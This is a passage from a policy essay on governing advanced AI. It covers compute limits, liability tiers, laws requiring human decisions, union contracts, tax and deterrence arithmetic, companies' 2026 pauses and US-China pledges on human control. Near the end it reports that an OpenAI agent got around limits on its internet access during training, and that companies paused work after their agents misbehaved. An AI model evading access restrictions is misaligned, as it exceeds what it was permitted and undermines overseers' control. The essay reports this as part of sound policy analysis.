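Regulators could lower the limit to keep up with efficiency gains, but they would have to cut it by 60% every year. After five years it would be about 10²⁵ FLOP, which would ban systems that companies had used legally when the rule began. Chips also get cheaper, so a forbidden amount of computing would fit into smaller and smaller clusters. Aguirre admits both problems and says the plan would still provide valuable time. The limit would therefore be useful only temporarily, and a lasting middle path would need something to replace it.

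A scaffold could get around the limit by splitting work among many copies of a model. Aguirre's accounting rules address this by counting every computation that could have affected an output, including work by other models, so sixteen agents passing files to one another count as one system. The rules also count the training of a large model whose answers were used to teach a smaller one.

But the count stops wherever a person has made a "significant change to the input". A company could pay someone to edit a few lines between one group of agents and the next, and argue that the count should restart. Training runs that a person looks at and discards also don't count, so a developer could make many attempts and keep the best. Regulators would have to decide how much human involvement is enough, a problem that also weakens laws requiring a human decision.

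A scaffold can also make a model much more autonomous with hardly any extra computing, and no limit on FLOP can detect that change.

### Liability that rises with the three properties

Aguirre wants liability to depend on what a system can do. The developer of a highly autonomous, general and intelligent system would be strictly liable, so a victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Everyone responsible for the system would share the liability, and executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that the system is weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable, or that it uses less than a tenth of the computing limits.

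Licensing would follow the same pattern. A safety case here is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
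| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off-switch nobody can remove |
| Above either computing limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

These detailed rules are stricter than the essay's general definition of AGI. A system counts as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it carry out tasks with many steps, and as strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best. Aguirre cited GPT-4 as a model that was not strongly autonomous. But a leading chat model of 2026 would probably count as strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, because a customer can easily put it in a scaffold. That deals with the scaffold problem, but it also means a hospital's AI adviser would need the same approval as an agent built on the same model.

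The law on hazardous materials sets a precedent by making companies strictly liable for cargoes such as explosives and radioactive waste. This gives a company a reason to take care as long as it could pay for the damage. Suppose an agent worth $500 million to its developer has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Full liability would cost the developer $1 billion on average, enough to deter release. But if the developer has only $10 billion to lose, its average cost is $100 million, and it will release the agent. Aguirre accepts that liability can't prevent the largest disasters and wants licensing to prevent them instead.

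The European Commission withdrew even a milder proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it somewhat easier for victims to sue. Wilson and colleagues note that the draft excluded systems in which a person played a role, and so gave companies a reason to describe their systems as having a human in the loop.

### Laws that require a human decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. It binds companies and public bodies, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that other laws authorise. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person affected can still ask for a human to intervene.

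The word "solely" limits the article's protection. Wilson and colleagues point out that most uses of AI probably involve a person at some stage, so the protection doesn't apply to them, and the public may learn very little about what that person does.

Courts have partly closed this gap. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled in favour of drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that the review was much more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Having a doctor sign two hundred orders unread may therefore not satisfy the law. But the drivers had to go to court to get their ruling, and most people who lose a job or are refused a loan will never do that.

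Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more demanding. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as many medical devices. Article 14 therefore has no track record yet, and Wilson and colleagues say its meaning is still legally unclear.

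California's 2026 ban on AI-only firing prevents employers from leaving a dismissal entirely to software, but a manager might still approve a list of names without reviewing their files. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2025. The ban is too recent for anyone to know how strictly courts will interpret it.

### What Green found in 41 policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) sorts 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines on such oversight into three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require officials to keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human input.

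He argues that all three depend on people recognizing when an algorithm is wrong and correcting its biases. Most of the research he reviews suggests that people can't do either reliably. The rules also do harm by making a bad tool look acceptable. For example, a court might buy software that predicts which defendants will commit crimes if released before trial, and answer critics by saying that a judge makes the final decision. If the judge usually follows the software, defendants gain little protection, while the vendor and the court can blame her for any mistake.

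The evidence for the first part of this argument is strong, though later experiments suggest that people working with an AI that outperforms them still do better than people without it, even if they usually do worse than the AI alone. The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is harder to test, because nobody can observe which tools a government would have rejected if it couldn't promise human oversight.

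Green doesn't want governments to hand decisions to the algorithms instead. He would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the tool without approval. People would therefore make their decision before the tool is in use, when they have time to think. The burden of proof would fall on the agency buying the tool, as it does on a manufacturer that asks aviation regulators to let it remove a pilot.

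### Whether the rule makes sense for general AI

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that human review is incoherent for many uses of general-purpose AI.

Their argument depends on what the person adds. When software compares two faces and reports a match, an officer considers information the software didn't have, such as whether the suspect was abroad that day, rather than repeating the comparison. The software also has a measured error rate. A general model might instead read a whole case file and write the assessment she would have written. To find a mistake in it, she has to know the right assessment already or work it out herself, so properly checking every assessment would save her no work.

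This is a serious problem, but "incoherent" is too strong, because some work is much quicker to check than to do. Suppose a model summarises a 300-page file in 20 statements, each with a page number. If reading the file takes five hours and checking a statement takes a minute, the officer can check them all in 20 minutes and catch any that are false. But she won't catch an important fact that the summary left out. The argument is therefore strongest for omissions and overall judgements, which she can't check without reading the file.

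Relins and Birks also doubt that governments can solve the problem by requiring review only when the stakes are high. A routine incident summary becomes a high-stakes document when a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child is in danger. They recommend that police prefer narrow tools where these can do the job, and pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have tested it on specific police tasks. Their paper is a preprint and reports no new experiment. The pause would also stop uses that officers could check easily.

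### The best defence of these rules

A rule that requires a human decision can be worth having even if the person doesn't improve average accuracy. It keeps trained people in place, so a hospital can go back to its doctors if the system turns out to be worse than expected. It also means somebody has to be able to explain the decision and can lose a licence over it. Green himself accepts that justice requires human judgement where a decision depends on ethics or someone's particular circumstances.

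The rule can also limit how fast an organisation automates if it specifies how much attention each decision must get. Suppose the law required a doctor to spend at least three minutes on every order she signs. Two hundred orders would take ten hours, so the hospital would have to hire another doctor or let the system propose fewer orders. Regulators could check the time spent from the computer's records and plant errors to see whether anyone was paying attention, without needing a court to decide what "meaningful" means.

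This is a good case for keeping people responsible for sentencing, dismissals and end-of-life care. It is much weaker for reading scans, where patients mainly want the right answer and a doctor's veto may make that less likely. A law protecting the doctor's role would protect the profession but harm some patients, and voters may not support it for long.

### Labour contracts

Unions can negotiate limits without waiting for a legislature. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract under which AI can't count as a writer. A studio can't use machine-written text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and can't force a writer to use AI. The contract also set minimum staff numbers for many television writers' rooms, which protects jobs more directly than the AI rules do. In their own 2023 contract, actors won the right to consent to digital copies of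 themselves and be paid for them. For wholly artificial performers, that contract required studios only to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024. Their union's contract, which runs until September 2030, bars fully automated equipment and restricts partly automated equipment. This resembles a middle path in one industry, since cranes can improve but people must still work with them.

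The difference probably comes from bargaining power. A port can't move, and importers lose money every day it is closed. In Mohseni's terms, dockworkers can do a lot of damage if talks fail. A film company can hire writers abroad, and a new company that makes videos with AI never signed the contract. Contracts also expire. The writers' 2023 agreement ran only until May 2026, so they had to bargain again while AI was improving.

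Most workers have no such contract. In the United States, about one in ten workers belongs to a union, and the programmers and office staff most exposed to AI are seldom members. Unions have also sought wider rules. The actors' union and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main US union federation, endorsed the Future of Life Institute's declaration, whose prohibitions are meant to apply to every AI developer.

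### Taxes and public buying

Governments could also change what employers gain by replacing people. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed several ways to do this, including taxing labour and machines equally. Acemoglu and colleagues had earlier estimated that US taxes took more than 25% of the return to labour in the 2010s, but only about 5% of the return to equipment and software after the tax cuts of 2017.

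Suppose a worker and a machine can each do a job for $100 before tax, and tax adds $30 to the worker's cost and $5 to the machine's. The employer pays $130 for the worker or $105 for the machine, so it would choose the machine even if its pre-tax cost were 23% higher. Taxing both equally would remove that advantage without anyone having to decide which software augments people and which replaces them.

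Taxing workers and AI equally would affect only decisions where the two cost about the same. If an agent can do a worker's job for $10, equal taxes won't save that job. A special tax on automation could, but officials would have to identify automation, which is hard because the same model may help one doctor and replace another.

Public buyers have more direct influence, because governments pay for much of health care and education. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want government experts to advise on whether products sold as helping teachers or nurses actually help them. A public hospital could refuse to buy a diagnostic system unless trials showed that doctors did better with it. It could also prefer narrow tools, as Relins and Birks do. These purchasing rules would bind only public bodies and their suppliers, but suppliers might then sell the same products to private hospitals. The rules would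 fail if tight budgets meant the cheapest system always won, or if hospital managers accepted the vendor's own evidence.

### The price of breaking a rule

Suppose a law forbids hospitals to use agents that prescribe without a doctor. A private hospital group would gain €30 million by using them secretly, and inspectors have a 40% chance of catching it. If G is the gain, p the chance of being caught and F the fine, the group loses by cheating only when

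p × F > G

The fine must therefore exceed 30 / 0.4, or €75 million.

| Chance of being caught | Smallest fine that deters a €30 million gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | €300 million |
| 40% | €75 million |
| 80% | €37.5 million |

If inspectors could also take back the whole gain, a fine of just over €45 million would be enough at a 40% chance of being fined. But many legal maximums are lower. For a breach of Article 22, the GDPR allows a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is more. A group with a turnover of €1 billion would risk at most €40 million. At a 40% chance, the fine would average €16 million, so the group would still profit by breaking the law.

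Each group that breaks the rule makes it harder to deter the others, because a group that obeys loses patients to rivals that cheat. If that loss is €20 million, the group's total gain from cheating rises to €50 million and the fine needed to deter it rises to €125 million.

No court can reliably fine a government. If a state thought a secret lead in AI was worth $500 billion and saw a 40% chance of discovery, other countries would have to threaten it with losses of more than $1.25 trillion to deter it. They could threaten sanctions or threaten to abandon their own restraint, though abandoning it would hurt them as well.

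Inspectors would be more likely to find a system that took longer to build. If building it took three years and they had a 40% chance of finding it in each, their overall chance would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, and the loss needed to deter a government would fall to about $640 billion. This favours limits on large data centres, which are hard to hide for three years, over limits on software. A government that accepted Aguirre's argument that nobody can win the race wouldn't need to be threatened.

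### Companies' promises in 2026

Competition had already weakened a promise by Anthropic. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Neither company promised to slow down alone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

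Companies stopped some work that summer, mostly after their own agents misbehaved. OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training, and the company announced a much broader pause for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

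These pauses cost money, and no law required them, so companies can restrain themselves when the danger is obvious. But each company chose what to stop and when to start again. The pauses were meant to make agents safer to use and did nothing to keep them from taking over people's work.

On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company agrees to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check its controls, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The companies are also supposed to make sure their models don't break into other systems.

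The auditors could be useful because companies have mostly judged their own safety. But the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a standard test, and a company that breaks it faces no fine. None of its four layers limits how autonomous a system can be or requires a person to make any particular decision. The accord could make agents more reliable, which would give employers more reason to use them.

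### The pledge between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the aims were to share ways of testing models before release, discuss how to keep human judgement in command, and have the two sides warn each other directly of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

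Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua's account was vaguer. It reported Xi as saying the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

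This agreement is the closest the two leading AI powers have come to endorsing part of a middle path. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. It isn't clear what makes an operation "major", or whether a person must choose the target or only approve the attack.

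Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, imagines a commander who asks an AI agent which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent decides which cameras to use, how to weigh conflicting reports and when to stop looking. If the commander then orders an attack on the other trucks, the agent has made most of the judgements behind that human decision. Davidovic concludes that militaries can't justify using such agents to combine battlefield data in lethal operations under current conditions. She also considers a ban unrealistic, because acting faster helps militaries win battles.

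The pledge hasn't reduced the competition either. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation". US Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but neither is law.

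Even if both governments mean what they say, neither can easily check the other. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but they would struggle to find out whether an officer had thought about an attack or simply approved it. In the calculation for states, the chance of being caught would be close to zero, so no realistic threat would deter cheating. A limit on computing would be much easier to verify, but neither government has agreed to one.
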